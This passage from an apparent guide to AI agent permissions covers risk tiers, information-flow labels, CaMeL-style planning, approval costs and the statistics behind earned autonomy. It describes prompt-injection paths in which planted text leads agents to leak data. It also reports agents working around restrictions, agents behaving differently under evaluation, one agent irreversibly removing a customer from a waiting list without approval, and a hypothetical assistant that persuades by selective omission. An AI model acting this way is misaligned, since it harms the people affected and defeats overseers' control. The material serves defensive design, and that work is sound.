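An interpreter, a tool that runs any program the agent writes, doesn't fit into any one risk tier. One call might add two numbers and the next might delete the customer database, and the only difference is the text in one argument. No checker can always work out in advance what a program will do. The company therefore has to rate the tool by the worst thing it can reach:

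tier of the tool = strictest tier among all the effects within its reach.

The office assistant's command tool belongs in the forbidden tier because the server holds the customer file and has a network connection. If the company puts the tool in a lower tier, it also puts everything the tool can reach in that tier. Such tools are common. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) lists code-execution tools in five widely used frameworks for building agents: AutoGen, OpenAI Agents, Semantic Kernel, LangGraph and smolagents.

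The remedy is to replace the broad tool with narrow, typed ones, as in Bhattarai and Vu's finite set of actions. If employees use the command tool mainly for sales reports and for restarting the print service, the company can offer two tools instead, "sales report for month M" and "restart the print service". M must be a month, so it can't contain a command.

Narrow tools make the assistant less useful. Someone has to write, test and maintain each one, and the assistant can't do a job that nobody foresaw. If an employee wants sales by postcode, an assistant with an interpreter could produce them in a minute, but one with only narrow tools can't until a developer adds another tool. This limit is probably acceptable in an office, but a coding agent can't work under it because its job is to write and run new programs.

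For coding agents, the practical alternative is a sandbox or a similar limit on what the broad tool can reach. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that intercept a browser's web requests or confine the process that runs a tool. How precise these limits are depends on how well a company can express its rules in terms of requests and files, and a rule like "don't tell one customer what another pays" is hard to express in those terms.

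Making the tools narrower wouldn't fix the hotel chain case either, because the price list and the email tool were already narrow. An email still needs a free-text body, which can hold anything the assistant has read.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Iyer and Babu call language-model agents confused deputies "by construction", since they act on instructions in ordinary language that may come from anyone. For example, a supplier without access to a company's price list can write to an assistant that has access and ask it to open the list. A stricter login wouldn't prevent this, because the database receives valid credentials from the assistant itself.

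The check must take into account whose wishes the call serves. Zhou and Zhang separate information that may influence a decision from information that may authorise it. An assistant can find the finance director's address in the staff directory, but having the address doesn't authorise it to send her the customer file. An invoice can likewise supply an amount without authorising the payment. They add that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. For example, permission to read a contract doesn't include permission to send it to an outside translation service.

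Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their gate, which hides risky tools until they are needed and authorised, doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool or passing it bad arguments after legitimate authorisation. For example, an assistant that answers customers needs the email tool soon after it reads their messages.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of powers instead of combinations of actions. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

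- A: it processes input that an untrusted party may have written
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with outsiders.

To steal data through planted text, an attacker needs an agent that can read the text, access the data, and send the data out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these capabilities. An agent that needs all three in one session should not run without supervision, such as human approval. This rule draws on a similar one for the Chromium browser and on what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

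Meta describes an agent for each pair:

| Properties | Agent | Restriction on the missing property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the customer's details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it has constructed itself |
| A and C | Research assistant that browses and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins |
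| B and C | Coding agent with access to internal production systems | The agent reads only material from trusted authors |

An agent may switch from one pair of powers to another during a session if the switch breaks the attack path. In Meta's example, the agent browses the web first, then permanently gives up outside communication before it opens internal systems. A monitor can enforce this because it only has to record which powers the session has used.

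The office assistant has all three properties, because it reads strangers' invoices, uses the customer database and makes payments. The company could divide the work between two sessions. The first would read the invoices and output only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The second, which would never see the emails, would check these against the register and pay. The amount would still come from a stranger, so the limits on payments would remain necessary.

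The rule is easy to apply but coarse, since access to one phone number counts as B just as access to the whole customer file does. The exception for supervised agents relies on people reading what they approve, and Meta concedes that a user may confirm blindly. The rule targets only planted instructions, and Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule doesn't cover. The PocketOS deletion required no untrusted input, so an agent with only B and C could have caused it while obeying the rule.

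Memory is another gap, because Meta treats a fresh context as a new session, but many agents keep notes between sessions. Bhattarai and Vu describe an assistant that stores one researcher's methods in a group's shared notes and later reveals them to a colleague. To prevent that, the restriction has to stay attached to the data.

### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes it on to everything derived from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label in their system, FIDES. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest combination. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dieter may read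 a price list, then a summary of both may go only to

{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dieter} = {Ben, Carla}.

If either source is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

A fixed program can check two rules before each tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, which addresses the confused deputy problem. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it. This second rule would block the reply to the hotel chain but still let the assistant discuss prices with Ben, so it is much more precise than banning all messages after the assistant reads a file.

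Costa and colleagues prove that this prevents data from flowing directly to the wrong recipient. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls might still infer something about the data. Preventing this would require banning nearly every visible action after the agent has read anything confidential, so they accept the weaker guarantee.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced a given sentence of its output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Once an assistant has read a confidential record and a stranger's email, everything it then writes counts as both confidential and untrusted.

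Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, study this problem, known as label creep, by simulating teams of agents on random tasks, without actual models. They measured the share of tool calls that ended up labeled "sensitive". When five agents shared tasks of 20 calls, including four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. The coordinator picks up labels from the messages it relays and spreads them.

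Linking all agents directly limits the spread, but the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped the creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a way to remove labels.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds of exception. Declassification releases particular confidential data, for example by telling a customer its own price. Endorsement treats particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, for example so that an agent can follow the instructions in a supplier's manual. Both make security depend partly on whoever grants the exception.

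### Planning without reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids much of the label creep by never showing untrusted text to the model that plans. It builds on an earlier design by Willison with two models, and works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores tool results in variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
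3. When the program needs something from a text, a second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns the value.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

Given the request "pay the invoices that came in this week", the program would fetch the invoices, have the second model extract each supplier and amount, then look up each supplier's account in the register and pay it. Text planted in an invoice might change the extracted amount, but it couldn't add a step that emails the customer file to someone.

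A wrong amount can still do harm, so step 4 matters. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, which also hides untrusted data in variables.

Writing the plan first doesn't work for some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list", because they can't be planned without reading the data. FIDES lets its planner open a variable, but everything the planner does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data. The planner can also query the second model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a company might accept it where it would refuse free text.

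The guarantee also fails when agents delegate to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent included text from a database in its message to another, which treated the message as its user's request. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached a planning model, and the last agent emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent was secure on its own, but the last one acted as a confused deputy for the database text. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result.

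### Tasks lost and approvals saved

These defences stop nearly all the attacks in current benchmarks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the test can't measure CaMeL's effect on that model.

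*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and multi-CaMeL lowered their completion by less than one further point. Stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so a company that adds some should expect a larger drop.

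*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In about 22 of the others, the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger model would probably reduce these failures. In at least 17, the policies blocked legitimate work, and a stronger model would help only if it found another way to do the task that the policies allow.

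Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences. Earlier evaluations had reported drops in task completion of up to 30%, but they compared a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that may do anything. In practice, a cautious company makes the undefended agent ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, the averages on AgentDojo were:

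| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Simple agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, their own system, tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can look for a route that needs no approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a text. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

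This is a good argument for labels, given how quickly people stop reading approval requests. But each endorsement carries more risk than the approvals it replaces, because a person who endorses an email with a planted instruction in effect approves every action that instruction calls for. Kolluri and colleagues assume that reviewers would stop actions that stem from an attack. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that this assumption is optimistic. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether to release private data depends so much on the situation, so the user still approves each call that would release it.

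### Rules over a session or a whole plan

In addition to labels, which track data, systems can use rules about the order of events. Zhou and Zhang describe monitors that check whether one event came before another, or search a graph of the session for forbidden patterns. *Bounded Agents*, whose tests assumed a compromised model, keeps a history and budgets for each session and rejects forbidden combinations. Its guarantee holds only if the program decides on calls one at a time. Otherwise, reading the price list and sending an email could each pass before the history recorded the other. These monitors all depend on observing every relevant event and on someone having written the right rule.

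A record of an agent's earlier calls is useful even when there is no attacker. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models, when restricted, often worked around the restriction instead of stopping. A monitor that judges each call separately has no record of earlier refusals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response during model testing. When a classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the test environment, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

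CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the planning model's whole program before any tool runs. Its rules can cover things that must happen, which Schneider's monitors can't enforce. For a team that handles security alerts, one rule requires that every incident ticket is eventually resolved or passed on:

AG(create ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate)).

AG means "at every point on every path through the program", and AF means "at some point on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the planning model tries to repair its program.

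In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose violations that CaMeL's rules for single calls mostly can't express, so the result confirms what CaMeLoT can do but isn't a fair comparison. Because CaMeLoT checks plans in advance, it could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts such as who can read a shared file when the plan runs. For the office assistant, CaMeLoT could ensure that every payment in the plan has a matching entry in the accounts, but not that the accounting system will accept the entry.

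### Harm outside any action boundary

Many bad decisions break no rule about data, actions or the order of actions. The office assistant might promise a customer a delivery date that the warehouse can't meet. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't catch a model that invents facts or misreads a request, so they propose replacing human approval only where its purpose is to stop attacks. A company can find the other failures by checking results such as complaints and late deliveries.

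An AI agent's bad advice can cause harm when a person acts on it. Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks* recounts a case at Meta in which an engineer followed an AI agent's faulty answer, believing that it came from a qualified colleague. The engineer's change exposed company and user data for two hours to employees who weren't authorized to see it, though Meta said that nobody had improperly accessed it. Restricting the agent's tools couldn't have prevented this, because the engineer already had permission to make the change. Labelling the answer as AI-generated or requiring a second check of the change might have prevented it.

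Persuasion is harder to detect because it may contain no error. Suppose the assistant summarises three suppliers' offers and omits the cancellation fee from the one it recommends. An employee then signs the contract. Every statement in the summary is true, and the allowlist permits reading offers and writing summaries. The assistant could write an equally one-sided request for another tool to the employee who decides what the allowlist permits.

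## Changing the list: evidence, authority and expiry

Eventually an employee will want the office assistant to do something the list forbids, or to stop asking permission for something it does every day. The company needs a fixed procedure that specifies who may request a change, who decides, what evidence they need and when the new permission expires. Hospitals have long had such a procedure for their drug lists.

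### How a drug gets onto a hospital's list

A hospital's formulary lists the drugs its doctors can order routinely, and a pharmacy and therapeutics committee decides what goes on it. The Joint Commission made such a committee part of its requirements for accrediting US hospitals in 1965. Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues (2021), in *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System*, set out recommendations for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. In outline, the procedure is:

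1. A clinician applies to add a drug and discloses any financial ties to its manufacturer. A sales representative may not write the application.
2. The committee receives a written review of the evidence in a standard format, with a reference for each finding and a clear label on anything that is only opinion.
3. The committee, which may include doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators, votes to add the drug, reject it or add it with restrictions. Some hospitals exclude people with conflicts of interest from the committee, while others let them speak but not vote.
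4. Staff build the decision into the software that doctors use to order drugs.
5. The committee reviews how staff are using the drug 6 to 12 months later, especially if people might use it wrongly.

The restrictions in step 3 work like a conditional tier. A hospital can require a specialist's approval, limit a drug to patients who meet certain criteria, or allow paralysing drugs only in operating rooms and critical care.

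Whoever asks for an addition to the list has to make the case for it. *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* (Schiff, Galanter and colleagues, 2012) presents a checklist of 48 questions, written after observing committee discussions that were "often subjective, unsystematic, and incomplete". The questions cover need, effectiveness, safety, misuse, cost and the quality of the decision. The committee rejects a new drug unless there is evidence that it is better than the existing ones. Likewise, if an employee wants the assistant to query the whole customer database, the company should first ask what the tool for looking up one customer can't do.

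Committees also fail in ways a company could repeat. Schiff and colleagues concede that members rarely have the time or data to answer all 48 questions. In *Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals*, committee members reported that they didn't feel able to challenge specialists from other fields. A finance manager judging a developer's request for a new tool may feel the same.

Doctors can also bypass the list by requesting exceptions. *Investigating physicians’ views on non-formulary prescribing* reports that drugs outside the formulary cost Qatar's main hospital group 61.5 million riyals in 2013 and 70.6 million in the first eight months of 2016, a rise of about 70% in the yearly rate. A committee has to look at the individual requests, not just the totals, to tell whether doctors were evading a sound list or the list no longer met their patients' needs.

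### What a clean record proves

The usual evidence for a freer tier is a run of actions that a person checked one by one without finding a mistake. If the agent fails at a rate ε and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of ε at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives ε ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The office assistant pays about 12 invoices a week, so its record would grow like this:

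| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Under a week |
| 250 | 1.2% | 5 months |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 48 years |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten correct payments in a row can't rule out an error rate of one in four. The rows for 250 and 1,250 match the points at which Utah planned to reduce doctors' review of Doctronic's renewals. Even at an error rate of 0.24%, the assistant would make one or two wrong payments a year.

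Tests before deployment have the same limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts. That model would complete a well-known test of 313 prompts with no harmful answers 73% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets the paper examines has 2,100 prompts, and even a result with no harmful answers would rule out only rates above 0.14%.

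A company can easily overstate its n, probably most often by counting payments that went through correctly after an employee rejected the bad ones. As *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes, that clean record is evidence about the employee, not the assistant. The company has to count every payment the assistant proposed and treat each justified rejection as a failure.

Reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch only a fraction d of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3/(n × d), where n is the number of cases reviewed. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the failure rate could be as high as 8.8% even if reviewers found no failures in 250 cases.

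Similar cases add less evidence than different ones. If the 1,250 payments were near-copies of 40 regular bills, the evidence could be closer to that from 40 independent cases, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 7%. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If 20 of the assistant's first 250 payments were in foreign currency, its failure rate on those could be as high as 14%.

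Restarting the count after every failure lets an unreliable agent pass eventually. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure, but if it can keep trying, it will succeed after about 1,900 cases and 19 failures on average. The company should therefore keep the whole record. The bound can still be low after a single failure, since one failure in 1,250 cases bounds the failure rate at about 0.38%.

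### What a record can't earn

The calculation is valid only if future cases resemble past ones, and a fraudster chooses cases that don't. A record of 1,250 honest invoices is almost no evidence of how the assistant handles a forged one. Once an attacker finds wording that works, they can reuse it, and the assistant's failure rate on it may be close to 100%. A good record can therefore justify requiring fewer approvals for payments, but not dropping the check against the supplier register.

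A new model version breaks the assumption too. The record covers only one combination of model, instructions and tools, and a newer model may be better on average yet fail on invoices that the old one handled well. Before switching, the company could run its stored invoices through the new model in a test system. Running 1,250 of them would restore the 0.24% bound for ordinary invoices without another two-year wait, provided the test system behaves like the real one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

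The agent may also behave differently once the checks stop. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn that agents can change their behaviour under evaluation to get better results. Random checks after the list changes partly address this, as long as the agent can't tell which actions someone will check.

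A track record can therefore justify moving frequent actions with small, reversible harms into the free tier. It can also justify loosening a condition in the conditional tier, such as by raising the amount the assistant may pay without approval.

A record of clean cases can't move an action out of the forbidden tier. Suppose a leak of the customer file would cost €2 million. Even if the company somehow collected 30,000 clean cases, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean an expected loss of up to €200 each time the assistant sent the file. The company also has no safe way to collect those cases. A change in the system that reduces the harm can justify a move, as when Railway began delaying deletions by software. Dayos, a company that automates office software, plans to follow this principle. Its IT agent may not touch production deployments or security changes, and Dayos will reconsider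 these limits only as safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection prove effective, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### When approval costs more than it saves

A list that is too tight also causes problems. Employees spend time on approvals, suppliers wait, and some useful work never happens. People who tire of the checks may remove them, as many programmers in effect did by writing very broad rules for Claude Code. AWS adds that treating every action alike can let a serious one slip through among the routine ones.

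As with hard stops, the company should require approval for an action only if the expected harm it avoids is greater than the expected benefit it costs:

r × h > b.

Here r is the share of actions in which the reviewer would catch a failure, h is the harm from one such failure, and b is the burden of one approval, including any delay. Failures that the reviewer would miss happen with or without approval, so they don't affect this choice, though they may be a reason to forbid the action.

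Suppose an approval takes three minutes of an employee's time, worth €2, and a wrong payment loses the full amount. After 1,250 clean cases, r is at most 0.24%. For an average invoice of €1,840, approval then avoids an expected loss of up to €4.42, which is more than it costs. For a €60 phone bill it avoids at most 14 cents. The two sides are equal at

€2 / 0.0024 ≈ €830,

so the company could let the assistant pay registered suppliers up to about €800 without approval. After only 250 clean cases, the same calculation gives about €170. The limits on running totals have to stay, to contain fraudulent invoices just below the threshold.

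Using the upper bound for r is deliberately cautious. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the freer tier, as a formulary committee does. If the company instead considered every failure rate equally likely at the start, its best estimate after n clean cases would be 1/(n + 2), about a third of the bound, and the threshold would rise to about €2,500. This caution costs little here, since approving all 624 payments a year would cost about €1,250. For an agent that handles thousands of small requests a day, it could cost far more than it saves.

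Dayos made such a division for its IT agent, scoring each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not act on the remaining 10%. This account comes from Dayos itself and includes no error rates, so it is better evidence that tiers are workable than that these particular tiers are safe.

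Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) widened its permissions for coding agents in stages. At first, only its own staff could use the agents, only on lower-risk systems and with no connections to outside tool servers. In the second phase, it is extending access to developers from other agencies and then to contractors, and allowing connections to approved servers. It has also let users run agents in a sandbox, where some commands no longer need approval, to reduce the load on approvers.

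### Who may change the list

Separation of duties means that nobody can both request a permission and grant it. This applies first to the agent, which could otherwise undo every other rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to prohibit agents from editing their own permissions, and to let designers or operators decide which actions need approval. An agent can also widen its powers indirectly, by starting a second agent with broader access. The agencies therefore want each delegation to carry an expiry time and a record of who granted it. They also want to keep agents from writing to the logs, which are the evidence for any later change.

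The employee who asks for a wider list saves time immediately, while someone else may bear the loss if the change goes wrong. The vendor benefits when customers let the agent do more. Neither should approve the change alone. Formulary committees treat a manufacturer's own summary of the evidence with "the utmost caution", and a company should treat a vendor's test results the same way. It should take the agent's record from the logs, not from the agent's own account.

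The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions. This is weak protection if the agents run on the same model and read the same text, because whatever misled one is likely to mislead the others.

A small company needs only two people to change the list, for example an employee who requests the change and a director who answers for any losses. Neither should be able to give the agent more access than they have themselves, a limit IMDA recommends for anyone who delegates to an agent.

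Tightening the allowlist can be simpler than loosening it. During a drug shortage, hospitals sometimes have to restrict a drug before the committee can meet, and they inform the committee afterwards. Any employee should likewise be able to suspend one of the assistant's permissions immediately on their own, but restoring it should require a second person.

### When a permission lapses

Permissions tend to outlive the reasons for them. An expiry date forces someone to make the decision again.

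Zeltser proposes a one-row record for each kind of work an agent does. The row for the assistant's payments might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Pays registered suppliers up to €800 without approval |
| Accountable person | Finance manager |
| Gate | An employee approves larger payments and can cancel any payment during the bank's 24-hour hold |
| Remaining risk | Wrong amounts on small invoices, up to the weekly limit |
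| Reasons to reopen the decision | New model version, changed tool or instructions, a wrong payment, an attempted fraud |
| Expiry | After six months, when every payment needs approval again |

The expiry date matters most, because a permission that continues until someone objects doesn't expire on its own. The program that checks actions should enforce the date, so that the stricter rule returns even if everyone forgets. IMDA also recommends reviewing an agent after model updates, tool changes, unusual behaviour or new legal requirements, with a lighter review for minor changes.

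Frequent renewals can become a formality, just like frequent approvals. A six-month limit makes sense for payments, but permission to save draft emails could last for years.

### Official advice and binding law

Most of the official rules written specifically for agents are advice. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, as guidance for organisations. IMDA, the government authority that wrote the framework, recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It prefers access controls to written instructions, and an allowlist's fixed checks are one such control. It suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. If no supervisor is available, or the agent tries something that no approval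 policy covers, the system should refuse the action.

Approving every message and payment would overwhelm most offices. IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee all of an agent's work at scale and leaves each organisation to choose its checkpoints.

The cybersecurity agencies are stricter. On May 1, the US cyber defence agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, restrict them to an approved list of tools and versions, and require a person's approval before any high-impact action. They recommend increasing autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. They also want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, which leaves little room for the cost-benefit rule above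 when an action is risky.

A later incident supports their concern about irreversible actions. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Australia's separate guidance for its government agencies also calls for human oversight and a way to roll systems back, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

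The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A substantial modification to the system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original one.

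These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act doesn't require a list of permitted actions, though an allowlist would be one way to make override and stopping effective. An office assistant that only pays invoices and answers customers would probably fall outside the high-risk category. If the company gave the assistant a tool for ranking job applicants, the company would take on the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Whoever approves a new entry therefore needs to check the law as well as the failure rate.
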